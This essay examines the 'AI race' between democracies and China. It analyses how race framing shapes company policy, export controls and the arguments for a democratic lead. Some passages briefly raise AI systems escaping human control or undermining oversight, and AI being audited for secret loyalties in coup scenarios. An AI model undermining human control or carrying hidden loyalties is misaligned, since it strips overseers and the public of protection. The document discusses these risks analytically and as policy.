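# Democracies, authoritarian states and the "AI race": the argument and its effect on company policy

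## What does an "AI race" between democracies and authoritarian states mean?

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The company wrote in *Responsible AI*, the post presenting its revised principles, that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights.

Many AI companies and governments argue that AI will bring military and economic power, that authoritarian states (above all China) would use that power to repress people at home and gain advantage abroad, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead. Politicians and executives often call this contest a race. "Race framing" means describing AI development as a contest between states that one side will win and the other will lose.

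The race framing is separate from the rivalry itself. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including the risk that developers would cut corners on safety. A government may face a real rival and describe it badly, and an executive may invoke that rival for reasons that have little to do with China. One has to know which race companies are in before asking whether the framing has changed what they do.

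### Three contests under one word

Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 for talk of AI competition. It counted any race between two or more actors, "such as governments or companies". People ordinarily use "AI race" just as loosely, for at least three contests with different competitors and prizes.

When politicians talk about an "AI race", they usually mean the contest between the United States and China for military and economic power. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes two examples from the US government. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "dominance in this global race" as its main goal, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that "speed wins" as he ordered AI into a range of military systems.

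There is less agreement on what either country would win. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) distinguishes several answers. If victory is military, a government guards its best models and keeps them from third countries that might leak them. If it is economic, the government wants its companies to sell as widely as they can, much as an oil exporter does. A government might also trade access to AI for alliances and so build a sphere of influence. In mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing had chosen among these goals. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the two countries: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both should avoid. They also quote David Sacks, then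 the White House's AI adviser, whose definition of winning would allow a country to win without being first to anything. In his view, America wins if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and loses if 80 percent uses Chinese technology.

The sides do not divide neatly into democracies and autocracies, either. In November 2026 the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are both monarchies.

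Companies compete for customers, investment and a small pool of researchers. An American developer's closest competitors are other American developers, though Chinese companies also compete for customers, often with cheaper models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats this as a separate race and puts the number of serious competitors at around five, "perhaps just two" and at most a dozen. Winning would mean earning enough revenue and raising enough capital to pay for the next generation of models while rivals fall behind. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a victory would last, because AI products have few of the network effects that protect a social network or an operating system, and customers can switch when another model becomes cheaper or better. If they are right, the commercial pressure to hurry is constant, with or without competition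 from China, because a company can lose its customers within months.

The remaining contest is to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as AI far more capable than that. (The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", so its statements about "SI" seldom concern superintelligence in this sense.) Being first might matter because AI that helps to design its successors could improve in a self-reinforcing cycle, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. A lead of months might then grow into one that no rival could close, and some writers think the winner could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues stress that at most one party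 could win the contest and that nothing guarantees the winner would be the United States.

National security circles see the AI race as a sprint between countries, won by the first to introduce AGI, according to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). In 2024, a US commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In practice, however, the race to AGI is between companies, most of them headquartered in the US, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

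Whether either side could win this race for good depends on how fast self-improving AI would advance, which is disputed. Arbel and Tokson argue that it would give a lasting lead only if its returns were exponential. They argue that returns diminish in most technologies, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the doubts about an intelligence explosion but consider the prospect itself dangerous, because a state that fears a rival is about to pull ahead may act before anyone knows whether the fear is justified.

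These contests overlap, and a Chinese company that overtook all its American rivals would change the standings in all of them. But winning different contests can require opposite policies. A government that wants to reach AGI first has reason to keep advanced chips from China, but one that wants the world to run on American technology has reason to allow their sale. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the developer Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip sales, while the chipmaker Nvidia has called such controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology.

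The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, considers the fusion of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. This fusion also makes the rivalry hard to measure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a "but China" bundle, in which people cite China's electricity supply, engineers, data or industrial use of AI as proof that it is winning, even though Chinese models have stayed behind American ones on general measures of capability. She argues that most of these strengths would matter little to the outcome if American developers slowed down for a time.

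### Leading without a finish line

Some people who want democracies to lead in AI dislike the word "race". Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) insists that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, but warns that "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". Anthropic expects a continuing contest on four fronts: how capable each side's models are, how fast its economy and government adopt them, how widely it distributes them abroad, and whether it stays politically stable through economic upheaval.

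The company does not fully follow its own advice. The same paper leaves out the idea of a finish line but keeps most of the race framing. In it, the company refers to a "race for compute", hopes that democracies will be "winning in 2028", and describes only two futures, one in which democracies write the rules for AI and one in which authoritarian regimes do.

Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that calling the competition a race makes deregulation look necessary when it is one option among several. They think an American lead is worth having, as it is in any important industry, but they want governments to weigh it against other priorities in the usual way.

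Describing the race as one without a finish line does not obviously reduce the pressure to keep racing, because a country in an endless contest never learns that its lead is large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and no one seemed to have a clear answer.

### Chips, models and company rules

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations done on them. Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient, because most gains in capability for more than a decade have come from using more compute.

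American and allied companies make the best chips, so the US government relies on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, chiefly to China. The controls that Anthropic described in May 2026 covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could train a model in a data centre in Southeast Asia on chips it could not lawfully import. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the Commerce Department released a rule against this in mid-November.

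Distillation is another way to get around a shortage of chips. A developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one, which costs far less than the original research. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose. Arbel and Tokson repeat this claim. Anthropic has both a commercial and a political interest in stopping the practice. The size of the campaigns does not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from them.

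Developers can also release a model as open-weight, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Chinese developers often release their models this way, and so has Meta. Advocates of a democratic lead see this as a security problem, but it is also a way for companies behind the frontier to win users.

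Two sets of rules govern what a developer does with its own models. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with them and can forbid, for instance, surveillance or weapons work. A safety framework specifies which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards they require. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, addresses the theft of its models, their misuse after deployment, and the risk that a system might deliberately undermine human control. A company can tighten one set of rules while relaxing the other, as Google did when it published an expanded version of that framework in the same post that announced its looser principles on use.

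### How an effect on company policy would show

If the race framing influences companies, the influence could appear in four places:

- **Permitted uses.** A company that believes democracies need better weapons and intelligence may open its models to military work.
- **Customers and investors.** It may turn away Chinese-owned customers, and it has to decide whether to take money from other authoritarian states.
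- **Lobbying.** It may press for export controls, or for lighter regulation at home. Anthropic's list includes tighter chip controls, a law making clear that large-scale covert distillation is illegal, and government support for exports of American AI.
- **Safety commitments.** It may shorten its tests or release a model sooner, for fear that a less careful rival will get there first.

A company that accepts a defence contract in the name of democracy also has an ordinary commercial motive, because the contract pays. Refusing a paying customer is stronger evidence of conviction because it costs the company money, although a developer may still gain if that customer would have distilled its models.

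A company whose executives talk of a race may still change a policy for some other reason. Google gave several reasons for changing its policy. It wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks, and that companies now worked amid a "global competition" for leadership. The post does not show which of these was decisive, or whether a motive Google left out, such as revenue from defence work or a change of government in Washington, mattered more. Arbel and Tokson write that a race may put real pressure on companies or may serve as a "convenient alibi" for those that neglect safety.

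A company's financial motive can itself result from the race framing, though. Suppose that officials come to believe in the race and spend more on military AI, and a company then rewrites its usage policy to win the contracts. The company acted for money, but the money was available because of the framing. An account that considers only the company's motives would miss this. The opposite mistake is to attribute to the framing what competition between American companies would have produced anyway. Ferguson expects that easing the contest between the superpowers would reduce the need for "mafia-like behavior" by the leading US companies, but that follows only if fear of China drives them more than fear of each other.

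One kind of evidence that can help is the reason a company gave for a policy at the time, especially in documents it did not write for the public. A reason is weaker evidence if the company gave it only after criticism began, or if it suits the official the company was addressing.

Timing also matters. Pressure from a race cannot have caused a policy change that came before it, and if the pressure was there all along, it cannot by itself explain a sudden change. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. Google first published its principles in 2018 and kept the weapons pledge for more than six years while such talk continued. The framing may have grown stronger or gained believers in government in that time, but an explanation has to include what was different by early 2025.

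Comparing companies is the most informative test where possible, because all American frontier developers face the same Chinese competition. If only those seeking defence contracts relax their rules on weapons, rivalry with China cannot explain the difference, but the contracts might. If a company with no such prospects makes the same change and gives the same reason, the case for the framing is stronger. Anthropic and Nvidia make opposite demands on chip sales, which suggests that a company's business influences what it thinks the race requires. However, only a few companies build frontier models, and they copy and respond to one another's policies, so none is a clean control for the rest.

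## Why do some argue that democracies should lead, and does the argument hold?

Advocates of a democratic lead have mostly made their case in essays and policy papers, and they seldom set it out step by step. Taken together, their texts contain an argument with five premises:

1. AI will soon shift the balance of power between states.
2. A country that leads in AI can turn its lead into a lasting advantage.
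3. Authoritarian governments would use that advantage to repress their own people and coerce other countries, and democracies would use it better.
4. Governments can preserve the democracies' present lead through policy, above all by denying China advanced chips.
5. A comfortable lead would give democracies time to make AI safe.

Most of the argument that democracies should lead in AI comes from three texts published in 2024. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the coming of superintelligence. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he wanted the United States to compete fiercely so that it would have extra time to work on safety. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in the Washington Post that the world faced a choice between AI led by the United States and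 its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments. He warned that the American lead was not guaranteed.

In October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", part of which describes a strategy for democracies called the "entente". North (2025) reprints the central passages with sceptical comments. Amodei wanted democracies to have the "upper hand" when powerful AI arrives. A coalition of them would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that backed its strategy for promoting democracy. In a longer extract, reprinted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition eventually isolates its worst adversaries until they are better off if they "give up competing with democracies". Tegmark says in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that other supporters of the strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush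 China".

Amodei made the case again in a darker essay in January 2026, and Anthropic turned it into a policy programme that May.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center". The company writes that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act now. Its paper describes two possible futures, one in which they secure that lead and one in which they don't.

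In the good scenario, the US government closes the gaps in its chip controls and disrupts distillation by Chinese developers. By 2028, American models are one to two years ahead and the lead is growing. Anthropic illustrates the lead with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. When American developers make another advance of that size in 2028, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Defenders in democracies use the interval to secure their networks. Chinese AI companies sell almost only to a small group of autocracies, and the US has leverage to get China to agree to terms on AI governance and trade.

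In the bad scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the lag by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling models that are cheap and good enough. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries. Chinese military hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

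This second future is milder than the summary that introduces it. In the summary, Chinese companies catch up with the frontier and even overtake America, and authoritarian regimes shape the world's rules for AI. In the scenario itself, Chinese companies never overtake America, and Beijing gains influence mainly over the markets that buy its technology. Anthropic also estimates the American lead at the time of writing as "at least several months", so the gap in the bad scenario is close to the gap in May 2026. The changes by 2028 are in how much the models can do and how quickly China puts them to use. The scenarios therefore support the claim that a narrow lead becomes more dangerous as models improve, but give much less support to the claim that authoritarian governments are about to take the lead.

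Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that it presents a false choice between two scenarios, partly because American and Chinese AI are already mixed. For example, the American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and it once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that had been trained to remove the censorship. Another objection, separate from Ding's, is that Anthropic varies chip policy, adoption and exports all at once, so a reader cannot tell how much of the good outcome comes from the controls the company is asking for.

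### Will AI shift the balance of power soon?

The argument's urgency comes from the expectation that the decisive capabilities will arrive soon. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic expected them "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. Ding points out that Amodei had named 2026 or 2027 a month earlier and that Anthropic now speaks of 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. The forecast has slipped, but only by a year or so, and 2028 is still within the range Anthropic gave after the summit.

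Ding's more serious objection concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. Anthropic claims that a government can field its model's new skills, in autonomous targeting for example, "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took far longer to spread. Electrification changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. As evidence for its claim, Anthropic discusses the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has become very short. Ding answers that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there.

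Ding considers whether AI could be different because it can help to build and install itself. He discusses an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code, and their main job became designing the AI agents' working environment and checking their output. He reasons that if a team of three had to reorganise itself this much, a whole economy or army will need a long time to do so.

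One of Ding's readers commented that Ding had hardly considered how fast AI might improve if it began to improve itself. Amodei gives a fuller answer in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepts that diffusion is slow in places but thinks the delay "merely" buys time. He writes that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that start-ups can replace old companies that are slow to adopt it. He was writing about jobs, though, and his answer does not apply well to war, because no start-up can replace an army that is slow to change its doctrine or procurement.

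Cyber operations support Anthropic's argument better. The company reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. An organisation can use AI to find vulnerabilities without first retraining soldiers or rebuilding factories. Ding concludes from the same collaboration that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly well protected and that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. This challenges Anthropic on who benefits, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes slowly. The premise about timing is therefore plausible for hacking but doubtful for the rest of military power.

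Slow diffusion may also be a bigger problem for China than for the United States. Anthropic's bad scenario requires China to adopt AI better than the United States does. Ding argues the reverse, because China has a "diffusion deficit". For example, the share of Chinese businesses that use cloud computing is half the American share. If he is right, China would benefit less than the United States even if its best model were as good.

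### Would a lead last?

A lead of 12 to 24 months is short by the standards of military power. Amodei thinks that denying China chips can hold it back for at most a few years, because it will eventually make its own. The argument therefore holds only if something happens within those years to make the lead permanent, or at least very hard to reverse.

Amodei argues that AI designing its own successors could become a self-reinforcing cycle that gives the leader a "runaway advantage", and he wants to be sure that no authoritarian country gets there first. According to Anthropic, a developer with more compute can run more experiments, which produce better algorithms. As models take over more of the research, each step happens faster, and an advantage in chips grows into a lasting advantage in AI.

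This works only if self-improvement does not run into diminishing returns and any technical advantage lasts. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make it short-lived.

Even a country with much better AI than its rival may also be unable to coerce it if the rival has nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Amodei is less sure. He imagines AI that locates nuclear submarines, manipulates the people who operate the weapons, or attacks the satellites that would detect a launch. He also suspects that a nuclear power might not retaliate even if a drone swarm were conquering it, because a swarm seems less terrible than a nuclear strike. He admits that these things may not be feasible, but says the stakes are too high to assume they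 aren't.

This last step is an argument from precaution, and critics of racing make the same kind of argument. Rendall and colleagues consider it foolish to ignore the chance that AI escapes human control, even for someone who thinks it probably won't happen. Precaution alone is not enough to decide which of two unlikely disasters deserves more attention. That requires estimating how likely each one is, and nobody has good grounds for a number.

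### What would authoritarian governments do with the advantage?

In support of the repression premise, Anthropic writes that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers (police, informers and soldiers) to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that need. Amodei adds that there are often limits to how cruel enforcers are willing to be, and that a government that no longer needed them would no longer face those limits. His essay describes how such a government might use AI to read all electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with it, find pockets of disloyalty before they grow, and follow every citizen with armed drones.

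Anthropic's main evidence is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. This is strong evidence that AI extends the reach of a police force, but it does not yet show that AI can replace one, because human officers still make the arrests and guard the prisoners. Replacing them would require machines that can use force, and Amodei notes that fully autonomous weapons are still to come. His claim is a reasonable forecast about robots and drones, but better chatbots alone would not make it true.

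This premise does not by itself establish that democracies should lead. A government does not need the world's best AI to repress its own people, as Xinjiang shows. North draws an analogy to a group with a crude radioactive bomb in a suitcase, which can do nearly as much damage as a country with intercontinental missiles. Amodei similarly concedes that even if several powers had comparable AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own population. If so, a lead over China would help people in China only if democracies used it to weaken the Chinese government's control. Amodei does want a coalition to "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. In 2024 he also hoped that democracies could send information and AI services past the censors. North sees no mechanism for that, since authoritarian governments are good at controlling both networks and handsets.

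Coercion abroad is a separate matter, because a government that is brutal to its own people can still be cautious towards other countries. Amodei fears that one country's AI could outsmart everyone else's "at every turn", as humans could outsmart mice. A democratic lead would help directly by preventing an authoritarian government from gaining that advantage.

The Chinese government might also spread repression by selling the tools for it. Ding shares the worry about surveillance but rejects the inference that authoritarian rule will spread around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see this inference as the reverse of an old American mistake, the belief that the internet would make every country democratic. They think Chinese technology is unlikely to increase digital repression in countries that have not already embraced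 authoritarianism. Anthropic claims that Chinese exports have helped existing autocrats stifle dissent. Both could be true, because exports can make an autocracy worse without turning a democracy into one. The danger would then be serious but limited to countries that are already authoritarian.

### Would democracies use it better?

The reasoning about enforcers applies to democracies as well as to China. Elected leaders who want to stay in office illegally need soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and AI could free them from that need. Amodei accepts this more openly than most critics acknowledge. His list of those who might misuse AI to seize power puts democracies that are strong in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of all other autocracies. Democracies normally have safeguards that keep their armed forces and intelligence agencies from turning on the public.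 But he writes that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards, and that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

Amodei gives an example from American law of how this might happen without a coup. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but he thinks it would probably let the government record conversations in public places. In the past no agency could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

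Amodei proposes that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate in all circumstances. He does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, because they have defensive uses, but he asks for caution. His main fear is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. In June 2026 he listed the state's place in the balance of power as one of five policy areas that AI would force governments to rethink.

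*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Forethought, a research group outside the AI companies, considers how one person or a small group could seize power with AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and the report concludes that such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. It recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most advanced ones among several parties, and buying AI for critical government systems from several independent suppliers. This advice is hard to reconcile with some ways of racing. A government that concentrated its best researchers and chips in one national project might reach AGI sooner, but it would also create the single point of control that Forethought wants to avoid.

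Indices of democracy score countries on a scale, and the United States, which is expected to lead the coalition, is not at the top. The Economist Intelligence Unit moved it from a "full" to a "flawed" democracy in its index for 2016 and kept it there in the index for 2024. A government with contested elections and independent courts remains a much safer holder of this power than one without them, so the comparison with China still holds, but it depends on those institutions continuing to work. Limits on government use are therefore part of the argument for a democratic lead, and dropping them weakens it.

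### Can policy preserve the lead?

The main tool is control over the sale of chips and chipmaking machines. Amodei calls blocking their sale to China perhaps the most important action to take, because China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips and he expects powerful AI to arrive within that time. He rejects the argument that America wins if China depends on American technology, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

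Ding warns that the controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips sooner, and may lead chipmakers to reorganise their supply chains so that future controls no longer reach them. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the controls and still cannot produce enough chips. Amodei adds that China is determined to build its own industry whatever America sells it.

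Much of this disagreement is about when AI will change the balance of power. If it does so by 2028, a chip industry that China completes in 2035 will come too late to matter, and the controls are well worth having. If the change takes ten years or more, as Ding expects, the case for the controls is weaker, because they will have had their effect too early and China may have its own chip supply by the time it matters.

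Anthropic's account also shows how leaky the controls are. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars to China. Anthropic reasonably treats such cases as grounds for stricter enforcement, but they are also evidence that enforcement is hard. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has also repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Amodei writes that American policymakers have largely rejected his proposals, and he blames the amount of money at stake. The premise should perhaps be that policy could preserve a lead for a few years if a government were willing to make the sacrifices required.

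### Does seeking a lead create the danger?

Critics from the study of international relations argue that a country trying to stay ahead can create a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which then arms in turn. The texts above contain a plan to outmatch China militarily, to isolate it until it stops competing, and to help democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Amodei means this as a defence of democracy, but a Chinese official might still see it as a threat and prepare for the worst case.

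Rendall and colleagues describe several ways such a rivalry could lead to war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a nuclear power that was falling behind might hand some launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Because AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, two governments could each believe they would win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first, perhaps by striking the rival's data centres.

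They are cautious about this last possibility, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to start.

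Advocates of a democratic lead answer that China is already seeking dominance, so American restraint would achieve nothing. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, told the US Senate in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" and has no interest in coexistence (Chhabra, 2025). He pointed to "dual circulation", a strategy for making China independent of foreign supplies while the rest of the world depends on Chinese ones. His interpretation may be right, but a government that feared being cut off from foreign technology would also try to become self-sufficient, and American controls have given China reason for that fear. This kind of evidence fits both an aggressive rival and a frightened one, which is why security dilemmas are hard to escape.

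Amodei also replies that agreements to slow down would not hold. If companies in democracies stopped, he expects authoritarian countries to keep going, because AI is so valuable and no one could enforce a halt. He thinks biological weapons may be an exception, since dictators do not want terrorists to have them either. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but they worry that it may start if it becomes convinced that America is doing so.

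Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take the objection furthest in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), on which Rendall and colleagues draw. They call a race to superintelligence "self-defeating" because the belief that motivates the race also implies that it is dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power over the others, that country's rivals have the strongest possible reason to stop it by force. Its developers also have to control an extremely powerful system while rushing to build it. If they succeed, whoever commands the system can overpower domestic opponents as well as foreign ones. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, also argues that the entente strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China.

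This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner, but it is weaker against people who want democracies to lead in AI as they might want them to lead in aircraft or medicine, because they do not expect a decisive advantage. Amodei is in between. He fears a runaway advantage for China and wants a "durable" one for democracies, and he has to accept that a durable democratic advantage would look to Beijing much as a runaway Chinese one looks to him.

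### Would a lead buy safety?

The safety premise makes the argument attractive to people who fear AI itself. Aschenbrenner, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it, for example by devoting extra work to alignment (making AI pursue the goals its designers intend) at the most dangerous stage. Amodei says democracies can "spend" a buffer of a few years on building powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic argues that when Chinese developers are close behind, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments become reluctant to regulate. The company also expects safety talks with China to go best when America is well ahead.

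Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan was supposed to work. He seemed to assume that China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the regime without unacceptable losses. He also assumed that the American government would want such rules, but Rendall and colleagues judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Ding is unconvinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation on safety. Governments may one day want to use the chips themselves to verify an agreement, which would be harder if the controls had led China to stop using American ones.

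Amodei's own text shows two other difficulties. The first is that a buffer against China would not stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei recognizes this and wants a common legal framework to restrain them, through industry standards and regulation. The second is that, as he says, policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals. Without such rules, a company that used its lead to do more testing would lose that lead to its American competitors.

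The other difficulty is that the argument relies on the same lead both to protect democracies from an authoritarian rival and to give them time for safety work. Any time they spend on safety shortens the lead that protects them. If American developers are 18 months ahead and spend a year on safety, they have six months left, which is roughly the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warns about. Amodei answers that democracies should be more careful while still going fast enough to beat the autocracies "comfortably". He calls his plan a path to a slight moderation, which is probably an accurate description of how much safety a lead of this size would allow.

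There may be easier ways to make a race safer. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem with every country, because no government has an interest in its rivals losing control of their AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would not require either side to trust the other or give up its lead, but a method that made a rival's AI more reliable could also make it more useful as a weapon.

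### Which premises carry the weight?

Most of the premises are forecasts about when AI will alter the balance of power, how long a lead will last, how far chip controls can slow China and what democracies would do with the extra time. Evidence could in principle settle these questions, but for now it is thin. What governments would do with the power is also an empirical question, but there is more evidence on it. China's use of surveillance technology is well documented, and the countries that Amodei wants in the lead have courts and elections.

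Most supporters of the argument believe that democratic governments have a better claim than authoritarian ones to write the rules for a technology that affects everyone, and few critics deny it. The harder value judgement is how much risk to accept to prevent an authoritarian victory. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a chance of more than one in ten of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction will accept much greater risks in a race than someone who thinks dictatorships eventually end.

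The most important claim in the argument is that a lead would last. If it wouldn't, being one or two years ahead would still have ordinary benefits, such as better defences against hacking, but these hardly justify extraordinary risks. If a lead would last, the stakes are as high as Amodei says, but the dangers are also as great as Katzke and Futerman describe. The argument then depends on democracies using their lead to improve safety, which is the premise with the least support.

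How a country stays ahead also matters. Amodei argues mostly for slowing China down by withholding chips, which would let American developers take more care than they otherwise could. A government or company that invokes the same argument to cut testing or avoid regulation uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide. The five premises give a reason not to sell China the best chips and not to stop development altogether, but they give American companies very little reason to hurry.

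## Is China running the same race, and how close is it?

The Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that goal does not settle whether it is trying to reach AGI first. The most alarming versions of the argument for a democratic lead depend on China trying to do so. There is much stronger evidence that China wants the strongest AI industry and the best military AI.

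### What Beijing has planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the 2030 target in its New Generation AI Development Plan. A more recent programme, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI across the economy. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that both aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He said Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology that will make many industries more productive, and that AGI is not their goal. He thinks China is running several races of its own.

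Chinese developers compete to make models cheaper to run, for example by activating only part of a model for each piece of text or storing its numbers less precisely. They compete for users by releasing open-weight models. They also want to put AI into machines. The robot maker Unitree announced it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

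Chan attributes this emphasis partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. The shortage makes the emphasis weaker evidence of what China wants, because a developer without the chips or money for the largest training runs will concentrate on efficiency whatever its ambitions. It might change course if chips became plentiful.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, wrote *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. The article, published in The Wire China in the second half of 2025, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and think current methods are a promising step towards it but probably not enough. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether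 they even want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They think the leaders want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports.

China has what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" for semiconductors. The government is trying to build nearly every part of the supply chain at home, and its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls. The state can evidently mobilise money and companies when its leaders think a technology is vital. So the lack of a similar programme for AGI is stronger evidence about their priorities, although chips would also be the first thing such a programme needed.

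### Companies, soldiers and superintelligence

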